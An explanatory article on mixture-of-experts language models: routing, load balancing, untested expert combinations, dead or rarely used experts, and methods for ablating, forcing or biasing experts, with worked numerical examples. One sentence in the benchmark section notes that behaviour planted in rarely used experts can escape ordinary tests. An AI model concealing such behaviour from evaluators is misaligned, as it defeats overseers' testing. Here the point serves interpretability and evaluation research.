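# Forced routing and expert ablation in mixture-of-experts language models

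## How a mixture-of-experts model chooses its experts

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model is a text-predicting neural network in which some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts. For each piece of text, a small learned component called the router scores the experts and picks a few to run. *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (Cai, Jiang et al., 2024) traces the idea back about three decades. Early versions ran every expert on every input and blended the results. Running only a few lets a model grow without a matching increase in computation.

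*OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) compared two models that each use 1.3 billion parameters (learned weights) per token: an ordinary "dense" model with no other parameters, and an MoE model with 6.9 billion in total. The MoE model matched the dense model's final performance after training on about a third as much text. It still took about half as much training time, because the larger model takes longer to process each token.

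The drawback is that most of an MoE model sits idle at any moment. Researchers have studied what the idle parts can do by disabling experts, sending tokens to experts the router did not choose, and changing the weight given to each expert's output. These experiments all act on the same component, the MoE layer.

### Tokens, hidden states and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). At each position in the text, the model keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, which encodes the token and what the model has computed so far about its context. The list has 2,880 entries in the two open models that OpenAI describes in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

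The hidden state passes through a stack of layers (also called blocks), each with two parts. Attention moves information between positions. The feed-forward layer then works on each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by weight matrices, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a last matrix, the down-projection, to return it to the original width. Each part adds its output to the hidden state instead of overwriting it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

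Because a feed-forward layer's output is added to the hidden state, a layer that contributes nothing at some position passes the hidden state to the next layer unchanged. The model still produces a prediction, which may be the same one it would have made with that layer's contribution.

### One layer, step by step

An MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many. The appendix of *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) sets out the order of operations in gpt-oss-20b, and other current models differ from it only in details:

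1. The layer normalises the incoming hidden state, which rescales it to a standard size. Call the result x.
2. The router multiplies x by a matrix with one row per expert, and in some models adds a constant for each expert. The outcome is one score per expert.
3. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores. This is top-k routing, and the chosen set is the token's route at that layer.
4. A softmax function turns the k scores into positive numbers that sum to one, the gate weights.
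5. Each selected expert processes x. The layer multiplies each output by its gate weight, adds the products together, and adds the total to the residual stream.

In symbols, close to those of Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, the layer's output y is

$$y=\sum_{i\in S} g_i\,E_i(x),\qquad g_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\in S}e^{s_j}}$$

where S is the set of selected experts, s_i is the router's score for expert i, g_i is its gate weight, and E_i(x) is what the expert computes from x. The router is strikingly simple for the job it does: one matrix multiplication, with no view of what any expert would have produced. The model repeats the procedure at every layer for every token, so two neighbouring words can take quite different routes.

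Models differ in whether they apply the softmax before or after selecting experts. If four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and k is 2, a softmax over the two selected scores gives gate weights of 0.73 and 0.27. A softmax over all four scores gives the same two experts 0.64 and 0.24, and the remaining 0.12 goes to the two experts that don't run. OpenAI's models apply the softmax after selection. So does Mixtral 8x7B, an early open MoE model from the French company Mistral AI, according to the formula in *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2024). OLMoE applies the softmax to all 64 experts first and, in its published formula, uses the selected experts' probabilities without rescaling them, so its gate weights sum to less than one.

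Applying the softmax before or after choosing the experts gives the same weights if the model rescales them afterwards. *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation* (2024) writes Mixtral's gate as a softmax over all eight experts, then a choice of two, then a division by the sum of those two weights. In the example, this again gives 0.73 and 0.27, because the common denominator cancels. Whether a model rescales at all matters more in practice, because it determines how the remaining experts' weights change when someone removes an expert.

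### Qwen3-30B-A3B and five other models

Much of the experimental work uses Qwen3-30B-A3B. It has 48 layers with 128 experts each, which makes 6,144 experts, and 8 of them run per token and layer. One token therefore passes through 384 experts on its way up the stack and misses the other 5,760. On the model's card, Qwen puts the parameters at 30.5 billion in total and 3.3 billion active, the ones that a single token uses. (The name abbreviates these two numbers.)

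| Model | Total / active parameters (billions) | Active share | Layers | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 / 3.3 | 11% | 48 | 128 | 8 | none |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 6.9 / 1.3 | 19% | 16 | 64 | 8 | none |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 16 / 2.4 | 15% | 27 (first one dense) | 64 | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.9 / 3.6 | 17% | 24 | 32 | 4 | none |
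| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 / 13 | 28% | 32 | 8 | 2 | none |
| Command A+ | 218 / 25 | 11% | 32 | 128 | 8 | 1 |

The share of a model's parameters that are active is larger than the share of experts used, because attention and some other parts run on every token. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, each token uses 8 of 128 experts, or 6%, but 11% of the parameters are active. OpenAI breaks down the figures for GPT-OSS-20B. The feed-forward layers hold 19.12 billion parameters, and each token uses an eighth of them (4 of 32 experts), or 2.39 billion. Attention adds 0.64 billion and the final conversion into token probabilities adds about 0.58 billion, which gives the 3.61 billion active parameters that OpenAI reports.

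Mixtral has a few large experts, while its successors have many small ones. Muennighoff and colleagues tested the effect of expert size by splitting experts into smaller ones while keeping the total size and computation fixed. Going from 8 experts with 1 active to 32 with 4 active improved results on two standard benchmarks by around 10%. Going further to 64 with 8 active added only 1 or 2%.

### Shared experts and load balancing

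DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Command A+ also have shared experts, which run on every token regardless of the router's scores. The usual reasoning is that shared experts can hold what every token needs, leaving the routed experts free to specialise. Designers disagree about whether this works. Muennighoff and colleagues found shared experts ineffective in their trials, and the Qwen Team dropped them from Qwen3 after using them in the previous generation. Cohere kept one in Command A+, according to the model card *command-a-plus-05-2026-bf16* (Cohere Labs, 2026). Shared experts keep running when an experimenter disables a routed expert, so a model that has them retains a minimum level of performance that Qwen3-30B-A3B lacks.

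All six models need some form of load balancing, which is pressure during training to spread tokens evenly over the experts. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. First, the more often the router selects an expert, the more training updates that expert gets, so without load balancing a few experts soon dominate the layer and the rest contribute little. Second, large models keep different experts on different chips, and one overloaded chip delays all the others.

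The standard method adds a penalty to the training objective:

$$L_{\text{balance}}=N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,p_i$$

N is the number of experts, f_i is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and p_i is the average probability that the router assigns to it. With one expert per token, the penalty equals 1 when f_i and p_i are each the same for all experts, and N when the router sends every token to one expert with probability 1. OLMoE's training objective includes this penalty with a weight of 0.01, which is small compared with the weight of the main text-prediction loss.

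Training software often computes the load-balancing penalty over only the few documents that one chip is processing. If those documents are all computer code, the penalty still pushes the router to spread them over all the experts, which discourages any expert from specialising in code. Qiu and colleagues computed the penalty over the whole training batch instead. Their models predicted text better, and experts specialised by subject, which the usual method had suppressed. Many experts had selection frequencies above 0.2 on mathematical text, whereas under the usual method none exceeded 0.15 on code or mathematics. Qwen3 uses the batch-wide version.

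Command A+ instead adds an adjustable bias to the router's scores. Training raises the bias for underused experts and lowers it for overloaded ones. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) reports that this bias gave better balance and performance than the auxiliary-loss penalty in models of 1 and 3 billion parameters.

An expert's usage frequency (the share of tokens for which the router selects it) is partly a training target. If two experts each process 6% of the tokens, this may only mean that load balancing worked.

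### Loss and perplexity

Most experiments on experts measure damage by the loss. At each position, the model assigns a probability to the token that comes next, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, one tenth gives 2.30, and a probability of one gives zero. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, which equals the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same average loss.

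Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so adding to the loss multiplies the perplexity. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) disabled a group of experts in Command A+. The loss on Arabic text rose by 1.80 nats, which increased the perplexity sixfold, from 8.2 to 49.

An average can also hide large errors on a few tokens. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B has a perplexity of 8.70 on WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text. Suppose an intervention raised the loss on one token in 100 by 5 nats and left the other 99 unchanged. The model would give each affected correct token less than a hundredth of its previous probability, but the average loss would rise by only 0.05 nats and the perplexity to about 9.1, which would look like minor damage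 in a results table.

### Watching the router and changing the route

Researchers can study experts in two ways. They can run text through the model and record which experts the router selects, how often, and with what gate weights, or they can change which experts run and see how this affects the output.

Researchers first studied how models choose experts by recording the choices, which takes little compute. Jiang and colleagues logged Mixtral's selections on different kinds of text and, to their surprise, found no obvious patterns by topic. Physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers produced nearly the same distribution over experts. The selections seemed to follow syntax more than topic. For example, the word "self" in Python code often went to the same expert, and so did the spaces that indent the code.

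Recording the router's choices is not enough to determine what the output depends on. A selected expert may add something that another selected expert also supplies, or something that later layers don't use. An expert that the router passes over produces no output, so recording can't reveal what it would have contributed.

Disabling an expert directly tests whether a prediction depends on it. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes a test with the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious". Zeroing the weights of one expert in one layer lowered the probability of "brain" as the next word from 15.6% to 3.9%. Since nothing else had changed, the prediction must have depended on that expert. If removing an expert changes nothing, the model may still have been using it, because another expert may do the same job.

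Recorded statistics might still be a useful shortcut if they predicted the results of interventions, as people who compress MoE models by deleting experts commonly assume they do. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested this assumption in *From Observation to Intervention*, using OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and an older Qwen model. They examined four statistics: how often the router selects an expert, its average gate weight when selected, the size of its activations, and how much those activations vary. At 200 token positions in each of five layers per model, they ranked the active experts by one statistic at a time and measured how the loss changed when they removed the top-ranked expert and, separately, the bottom-ranked one. If the statistic tracked importance, removing the top-ranked expert should reliably raise the loss more.

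After correction for multiple tests, none of the statistics predicted harm in any of the 60 combinations of model, layer and statistic. The difference in harm was always less than 0.23 of its own standard deviation. The control ranked experts by their gate weight on the current token, which is known only after running the model on that token. This ranking predicted harm only in OLMoE's last layer, with an effect of 0.231.

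For the variability of activations in the older Qwen model's last layer, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 0.36, close to the successful control's 0.09 to 0.37. Engmann and colleagues ruled out the Qwen case because a second, rank-based test did not confirm it. The audit is good evidence that none of the four statistics reliably indicates what an expert does for a particular token, but it is much weaker evidence that they carry no information. Engmann and colleagues do not claim that the effects are zero.

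## Why training and testing leave most expert combinations unexamined

Recording the router's choices can't show what an unselected expert would have added, and standard training doesn't measure it. Yoon and colleagues call this gap in training the counterfactual blind spot and derive it from the formulas for the layer's output and for load balancing. Benchmarks are similarly limited because they grade only the answers that the chosen routes produced.

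### The blind spot in the training signal

Training changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. To find that direction it uses the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the parameter changes. A router score affects the loss only through the gate weights. If the score of a selected expert rises a little, its gate weight rises and the others shrink in proportion, so the layer's output y moves towards that expert's output. For the loss C on one token, this gives

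$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j}=\mathbf{1}\{j\in S\}\;g_j\;\nabla_y C\cdot\bigl(E_j(x)-y\bigr)$$

The last factor compares expert j's output with the whole mixture's output. If moving the output towards E_j(x) would lower the loss, the gradient is negative and training raises the score. The indicator at the front is one for selected experts and zero for the rest. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, it is zero for 120 of the 128 experts, for every token at every layer.

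Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, only the top two run, and the expert with score 0 would have predicted the next token far better than either. Raising its score to 0.5 changes nothing, because the same two experts still run. The loss drops suddenly when its score passes 1 and it replaces one of them. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in the score, so it doesn't reflect that drop.

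The formula assumes a softmax over the selected scores only. OLMoE applies the softmax to all 64 scores and doesn't rescale the selected weights. Raising an unselected expert's score therefore slightly shrinks the gate weights of the experts that run, so the gradient isn't exactly zero, but it still doesn't involve the unselected expert's output. *VER* (2025), a robotics paper that analyses top-k routers, describes these updates as weak and indirect for the same reason.

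Load balancing does act on experts that didn't run. In a batch of T tokens, the gradient of the standard penalty for one token's score for expert j is

$$\frac{N}{T}\,q_j\Bigl(f_j-\sum_i q_i f_i\Bigr)$$

where q_j is the probability that the router gives expert j on this token, and f_j is the fraction of the batch's expert selections that go to expert j. The bracket is positive if expert j is busier than the average expert, weighted by this token's probabilities, and training then lowers its score. If expert j is less busy, training raises it. Neither E_j(x) nor the loss on the token appears anywhere. If the router gives the same probabilities on a word in a chess problem and a word in a recipe, the penalty changes both sets of scores identically, even if the underused expert would help with the chess and spoil the recipe. Yoon and colleagues found the same property in the other load-balancing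 methods that current open models use, including the adjustable bias.

This blind spot is only partial. Load balancing makes underused experts run more often, as Yoon and colleagues concede, and once an expert runs on a token, the loss reflects its effect. The router also uses the same weights for every token, so when training raises an expert's score on one token, it tends to raise it on similar tokens where the expert hasn't run yet. But standard training never compares two routes on the same token, and nothing reliably leads the router to select an expert for text unlike anything that expert has processed, even if it would be useful there.

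Routing also settles early in training. According to *Ban&Pick* (2025), about 60% of OLMoE's routing decisions had settled after 1% of pretraining, and in OpenMoE, an older open model, about 80% had settled after 40%. The experts keep changing long after that, so many routes were set while the experts were still poorly trained.

Nobody knows the ideal routes in a full-size model, so it is hard to check how much this hurts performance. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) built a small setting where they could make a good guess at the ideal routes. They trained models with one MoE layer of 32 experts, using 4 per token, on Wikipedia articles in eight languages, and reserved four experts for each language. Sending every token to its own language's experts gave worse results than letting the router learn. But when they did this only for the half of the tokens most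 clearly tied to one language, and let the router choose for the rest, the loss was lower than with any learned router they tried.

Falke and colleagues imposed these routes during training, so the experts developed differently. Their result shows that ordinary training can settle on a worse division of labour than one a person could specify. It doesn't show that a finished model contains better routes than the ones it uses, though Yoon and colleagues did find such routes on hard tokens. In *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss*, Lv, Ma and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is the lack of any explicit link in MoE training between the router's decisions and what the experts can do, and they propose an extra loss term to create one.

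### 1.43 trillion routes per layer

Muennighoff and colleagues count a layer's possible routes with the binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose k experts from N. For Qwen3-30B-A3B this is

$$\binom{128}{8}=1{,}429{,}702{,}652{,}400$$

or about 1.43 trillion, of which each token takes one. The number grows quickly as models move to more and smaller experts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, gives the newer Qwen3.5-397B-A17B 512 routed experts per layer, of which 10 run.

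| Model | Routed experts selected | Possible routes per layer | Average use of an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 8 | 28 | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 of 32 | 35,960 | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 75 million | 9.4% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 4.4 billion | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 1.43 trillion | 6.25% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 10 of 512 | 3 × 10²⁰ | 2.0% |

*Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) puts Qwen3's pretraining text at about 36 trillion tokens. If those tokens were spread evenly over the routes of a single layer, each route would get 25. Any two of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 48 layers together allow about 2 × 10²⁴ combinations, so training can have run at most one in 57 billion of them. In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues reach a similar conclusion while counting only the top-scoring expert at each layer.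 A model with 24 layers of 16 experts has about 10²⁹ such paths, while a large training run has roughly 10¹³ tokens.

A huge number of untried routes doesn't imply a huge store of untried abilities. Many routes differ only in one expert with a small gate weight. And since a layer's output is a weighted sum, running all 128 experts on a token is enough to calculate that layer's output for every one of the 1.43 trillion routes. (What the later layers would do with each output is another matter.)

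Gu and colleagues also found evidence that a model can do without most paths. They trained a small model whose neighbouring layers share router weights, and after 5,000 steps they restricted it to its most frequent paths for the rest of training. Its average benchmark accuracy was 48.86% with 500 paths and 46.22% with 10, compared with 48.71% with no restriction. At least in a model of that size, most combinations may go unused because they would add little to its accuracy.

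### Experts that almost never run

Sparse routing can mislead a tester in three ways. The router may almost never select an expert, or it may select the expert often but not on the kind of text in the test. It may also select an expert that contributes almost nothing to the output, in which case a tester could wrongly infer from the usage figures that the expert has a function.

Suppose that the router selects some expert on one token in a million, and that a benchmark contains 100,000 tokens. If the uses are independent of each other, the chance that the expert runs at least once is

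$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000}\approx 1-e^{-0.1}\approx 9.5\%$$

A tester would need about 3 million tokens for a 95% chance of seeing this expert used at least once, assuming its uses are independent. Real uses aren't, because text on one subject tends to be routed to the same experts repeatedly. If this expert's uses came in runs of 50 tokens, the chance of seeing it in the benchmark would be only about 0.2%. Even if the expert does run, a single use affects one token in one answer, which would hardly change a benchmark average.

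Few experts are this rare over a whole training corpus. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router selects eight of 128 experts for every token, so average use is always 6.25%, and load balancing keeps individual experts from falling far below that. An expert with average use would run about 6,250 times in the 100,000-token benchmark. One that runs once in a million tokens is 62,500 times rarer than average, and during training the load-balancing penalty would keep raising its router scores.

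Small samples can give a different impression. *PRIME* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 24.5% of the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B had "near-zero usage", which it doesn't define. The sample was 32 passages of web text, code and mathematics, totalling 65,536 tokens. Thirty-two passages can't cover many subjects, so an expert for medieval history or Thai grammar might well look unused.

In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined three of the same model's layers on 1.5 billion tokens. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a layer's output into many features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as import statements in Java code. The layer's output is a sum over experts, so they could calculate how much each expert contributed to each feature. They counted an expert as a main source of a feature if it supplied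 at least a fifth of the total contribution. Every one of the 128 experts in each layer was a main source of at least 83 of about a million features. None of those 384 experts was idle on this large corpus, although the other 45 layers could differ.

### Experts that run on other kinds of text

Suppose 6.25% of a training corpus is in Arabic, and one expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B runs on every Arabic token and no others. Its usage is exactly average, so load-balancing statistics would show nothing unusual, but an English benchmark of any length would never run it.

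Real experts are less clear-cut, but the pattern is common. In *MoE-Beyond*, Gavhane, Chawla and colleagues (2025) counted how often each of the 64 experts in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite was selected. Over 122 prompts, the experts had similar totals, from about 800 to 1,400 each. On a single prompt, only about six experts ran a significant number of times.

Current load balancing lets experts specialise by subject, and to some extent causes them to. Qiu and colleagues showed that a penalty computed over the whole batch allows this specialisation, as long as expert use evens out across the batch. Falke and colleagues saw the same effect in small models. Balancing over one document at a time created a direct trade-off between even use and specialisation, and balancing over more documents reduced it. The choice of balancing method mattered much less than the number of documents.

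Experts can have narrow specialities. In one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, Zhuo and colleagues found an expert for which 86.7% of a sample of its features concerned Java development, compared with 1.9% of features from the other experts. Another expert in the layer covered web pages, and a third covered geometry. A language model, GPT-5.5, wrote the descriptions and judged the matches, so the percentages depend on its judgement. Of the layer's 128 experts, 28 had labels related to computing and only one had a label that mentioned art. A test of Python and algebra could produce a lot of activity in this layer and still reveal little about the Java expert.

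An expert that the router rarely selects on a subject can still matter to it. The 2026 paper *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* found that, on a mathematics dataset, DeepSeek-V2-Lite relied on a small group of experts, with a long tail that the router selected less than 2% of the time. Yet keeping only the most used 75% of experts reduced performance on mathematical reasoning by more than 10%. An expert can also hold a fact that a prompt calls for and still score too low to run.

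### Experts that run and add almost nothing

A selected expert can contribute very little to a given feature. At layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, Zhuo and colleagues ranked the eight selected experts by gate weight and, separately, by their contribution to each active feature. The largest gate weight averaged 23.1% and the smallest was 7.4%, while the largest contribution averaged 51.2% and the smallest was 0.5%.

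The 0.5% somewhat exaggerates the contrast because Zhuo and colleagues counted negative contributions as zero. An expert that suppresses a feature therefore looks the same as one that has no effect on it, and at this layer 1.29 of the eight experts had negative contributions on average. They also ranked the experts separately for each feature. An expert that ranks last for one feature may rank first for another, so the figures don't show that any expert is useless.

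Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) provide much stronger evidence, describing what they call silent expert death. They trained models of 60 and 180 billion parameters with 768 routed experts per MoE layer, 8 of them active per token, and one shared expert. In the lower layers, the routed experts' weights first grew and then shrank to less than a tenth of their initial size. The training and validation losses kept falling normally, and the load-balancing measures came to look healthy too. The router was still distributing tokens among the 768 experts in an affected layer, but when Jin and colleagues switched off all of those experts, the model's quality hardly changed.

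Part of the cause is AdamW, the optimiser that turns gradients into weight changes. AdamW divides each weight's recent average gradient by the gradient's typical size plus a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, to prevent division by zero. If the typical size is only 10⁻¹⁰, the constant dominates and cuts the update to about 1% of what it would otherwise be. Meanwhile, weight decay, a separate rule that steadily shrinks all weights, continues at full strength. Jin and colleagues could restore the weights to a normal size by reducing the constant or switching to another optimiser, but the experts' performance on downstream tasks didn't improve to match.

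Jin and colleagues trace the deeper problem to the first few thousand training steps. If later layers learn to manage without a lower layer's experts, those experts receive almost no training signal and rarely recover. To prevent this, they briefly made the first MoE layer predict the next token by itself, so that later layers couldn't compensate for it. In the 180-billion-parameter model, doing this for 4,000 of 135,000 steps prevented the collapse and raised scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two broad knowledge tests, by 2.8 and 4.8 points. Without that comparison, researchers could not have told from the damaged model's loss curve that a better model was possible.

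They deliberately used an unusually sparse, narrow and deep design to make the failure easier to see, so it may be milder in other designs. But they also report collapsed layers in the released models MiMo-v2.5-pro, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8-Max. In some layers of another released model, Kimi-K3, the load-balancing bias overrides the router's first choice on more than 70% of tokens, and occasionally promotes an expert that the router ranks below 400th. If such a layer uses its experts evenly, much of that evenness comes from the bias and may not be a good guide to which experts suit the tokens.

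The usual monitoring measures miss these problems because they only count tokens. One of them, MaxVio, takes the number of tokens sent to the busiest expert, subtracts the average number per expert, and divides by that average. It is zero when all experts receive the same number of tokens, even if they all output nothing. Li, Jin and colleagues, an overlapping group, describe a related failure in models with 512 experts. In early layers, the router's scores for its first and eighth choices can be almost equal, which suggests that the selected experts are close to interchangeable with others ranked near them. The token counts look ideal even though much of the layer is redundant. They propose applying the same formula to the total gate weight each expert receives, which reveals some imbalances that token counts miss. But gate weights don't measure an expert's output either, so a layer of dead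 experts could still pass this check.

### What a benchmark score certifies

A benchmark score measures the quality of a model's answers using the routes its router chose for the benchmark prompts. It is good evidence of how the model will perform on similar prompts, because the router will mostly choose similar routes. If the model does well on those, the trillion other routes that went untested make no practical difference. The score is weaker evidence when the kind of text changes, or when someone alters the router or removes experts, because tokens may then take routes the benchmark never tested.

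A score also can't show how much of the model produced it. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Ying, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured the proportion of a model's neurons (the individual units inside experts) that contributed most to its answers on seven benchmarks. As OLMoE trained from 0.5 to 5 trillion tokens, this proportion first rose as performance improved, then fell while performance kept improving. They interpret the later fall as a sign of better generalisation, which is plausible but rests mainly on correlations between models.

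A good score is even weaker evidence that a model lacks some behaviour. Researchers have found that ordinary tests can miss behaviour planted in rarely used experts. To rule out such behaviour, a tester has to find prompts that make those experts run, or intervene and run them directly.

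## How to disable, force or reweight an expert

An experimenter can change an MoE layer at three points: the router's scores, the set of experts that run, and the gate weights. Papers often use "ablation" (disabling a component to see what happens) for different kinds of changes, and the choice between them can reverse a result.

For example, a layer might have four experts and run two on each token. On one token, the router's scores are 2.0, 1.5, 0.5 and −1.0, and the experts' outputs, simplified to single numbers, are 4, 1, −2 and 10. Experts 1 and 2 have the highest scores, so they run. A softmax over their two scores gives gate weights of 0.622 and 0.378, and the layer's output is 0.622 × 4 + 0.378 × 1 = 2.87.

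### Taking an expert away

The simplest change is to zero one selected expert's output and leave everything else alone. For expert e,

$$y_{\text{zero}}=y-g_e\,E_e(x)$$

Zeroing expert 1 leaves 0.38. This tests whether the prediction depends on what expert 1 added, with the other contributions held fixed. In their audit, Engmann and colleagues zeroed one expert at a time, for one token in one layer. They recorded the change in loss and how far the layer's output moved, which by the formula is the gate weight times the length of the expert's output vector. The output can move a long way without changing the loss if later layers don't use the difference.

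Zeroing an expert's output also removes what the expert adds to every token. Replacing the output with the expert's average over many tokens removes only the part specific to the current token. If expert 1's average output is 3, the layer's output becomes 2.24, much closer to normal. MoNE, a model compression method, permanently replaces the experts it deletes with such averages.

Another option is to remove the expert and scale up the remaining gate weights until they sum to one again:

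$$y_{\text{renorm}}=\frac{y-g_e\,E_e(x)}{1-g_e}$$

Expert 2 then has a gate weight of 1, and the output is 1.0. This tests what the other selected experts would produce without expert 1. In *Awakening Dormant Experts*, Hu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measure an expert's importance in a similar way, dividing its gate weight among the remaining experts in proportion to their own weights.

Masking sets the expert's score to minus infinity before the router selects experts, so the router selects the next-ranked expert instead. With expert 1 masked, experts 2 and 3 run with gate weights of 0.731 and 0.269, and the output is 0.19. Deleting an expert from a model has the same effect, so masking is the right way to test whether the model needs that expert. It is a poor measure of the expert's contribution, because the result also depends on the replacement. Here, expert 3 pushes the output in the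 opposite direction from expert 1, so masking makes expert 1 look more important than zeroing does. If expert 3 had been a copy of expert 1, with an output of 4, the masked output would have been 1.81, and expert 1 would have looked less important than it does with zeroing.

*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) lowers the expert's score only to the lowest in the layer, to avoid a very negative score that would flatten the differences between the remaining gate weights. This can't happen with an ordinary softmax, because the ratio of two gate weights depends only on the difference between their scores. The precaution makes sense for a router that first rescales each score using all the others.

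### Putting another expert in

To find out what an unselected expert would have done, the experimenter replaces the router's set S with a chosen set S*:

$$y_{\text{force}}=\sum_{i\in S^*} g^*_i\,E_i(x)$$

The experimenter can pick S* by hand, at random or by rank, but must also choose the gate weights g*. Suppose expert 4 replaces expert 2 alongside expert 1. If the gate weights come from the router's own scores ("natural" gates), they are 0.953 and 0.047, and the output is 4.28. With equal gates of 0.5 each, the output is 7.0.

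Expert 4 has the largest output in the layer, 10, but its natural gate reduces that to 0.47. A tester who saw only this result might conclude that expert 4 has little effect here, when the result mostly reflects the router's low score. Equal gates multiply the expert's weight by more than ten, which may give later layers a hidden state unlike any in training. If the model then produces nonsense, the cause could be that unusual input rather than what expert 4 does. Running both versions at least shows how much the result depends on the gate.

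Yoon and colleagues use natural gates. They sample alternative routes from the 32 highest-scoring experts, recompute the softmax over the new set, and run the rest of the model forward. In *Unchosen Experts Can Contribute Too*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) instead use what they call rank-k routing, which runs only the expert ranked k-th and gives it a gate weight of 1. In the example, ranks 1 to 4 give outputs of 4, 1, −2 and 10. In Mixtral, the predictions moved further from the normal ones as k rose from 2 to 8. Some of this is expected from the gates alone, because setting the weight to 1 raises the eighth-ranked expert's weight much more than the second's. Rank-k routing also runs one expert where Mixtral normally runs two.

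### Adding a bias to a score

An experimenter can make an expert more or less likely to be selected, without fixing the choice, by adding a bias to its router score. The router then selects the k experts with the highest s_i + b_i, where s_i is expert i's original score and b_i is the bias. The gate weights can be computed from either the original scores or the biased ones.

Adding 3 to expert 4's score raises it from −1.0 to 2.0, so expert 4 displaces expert 2. If the bias affects selection only, the output is 4.28. If it also affects the gate, the two selected experts have equal scores and the output is 7.0. On this token, these outputs match those from forcing expert 4 in with natural gates and with equal gates, respectively. On other tokens they may differ, because expert 4 still won't run if its score is more than 3 below the cut-off. A bias of 2 would not have changed the output on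 this token.

| Intervention | Experts that run | Gate weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 2 | 0.62, 0.38 | 2.87 |
| Zero expert 1 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Replace expert 1's output with its average, 3 | 2 | 0.62 (average), 0.38 | 2.24 |
| Remove expert 1 and renormalise | 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Mask expert 1 | 2 and 3 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Force expert 4 in beside expert 1, natural gates | 1 and 4 | 0.95, 0.05 | 4.28 |
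| The same with equal gates | 1 and 4 | 0.50, 0.50 | 7.00 |
| Rank-4 routing | 4 | 1 | 10.00 |

A negative bias is a soft form of masking. Sharma, Godbole and Shrivastava (2026), in *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking*, tried penalties of 2 and 5 alongside full masking. A penalty of 2 would lower expert 1's score to 0, below expert 3's, so on this token it would have the same effect as masking. Expert 1 would still run on a token where its lead was large enough to absorb the penalty.

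The effect of a bias depends on the scale of the values it is added to. Hu and colleagues add up to 0.1 to the router's probabilities, after the softmax. In Qwen3-30B-A3B the average probability is 1/128, or about 0.008, so the largest bias is about 13 times the average. Adding 0.1 to an expert's score before the softmax would raise that expert's odds by only about 10%.

Some models have a selection-only bias built in. Moonlight, an open model with 16 billion parameters, uses a sigmoid function to convert each score into a number between 0 and 1, then adds a learned bias when choosing experts but not when computing their gates. Setting the original score to minus infinity therefore only lowers the converted score to 0. An expert with a large enough bias could still be selected, with a gate weight of zero, and take the slot of a substitute. To prevent this, the mask has to be applied after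 the bias is added.

### Gate size as a source of artefacts

Gate weights need particular care in models such as OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which apply softmax across all experts and don't rescale the selected weights.

In a model of that kind, the four experts in the example would have probabilities of 0.532, 0.323, 0.119 and 0.026, and the first two would serve directly as gate weights. Masking expert 1 before the softmax spreads its 0.532 over the others, so expert 2's gate weight more than doubles, to 0.690. An experimenter who wants to remove expert 1 without amplifying the others can select experts 2 and 3 but keep their original probabilities, 0.323 and 0.119, as gate weights.

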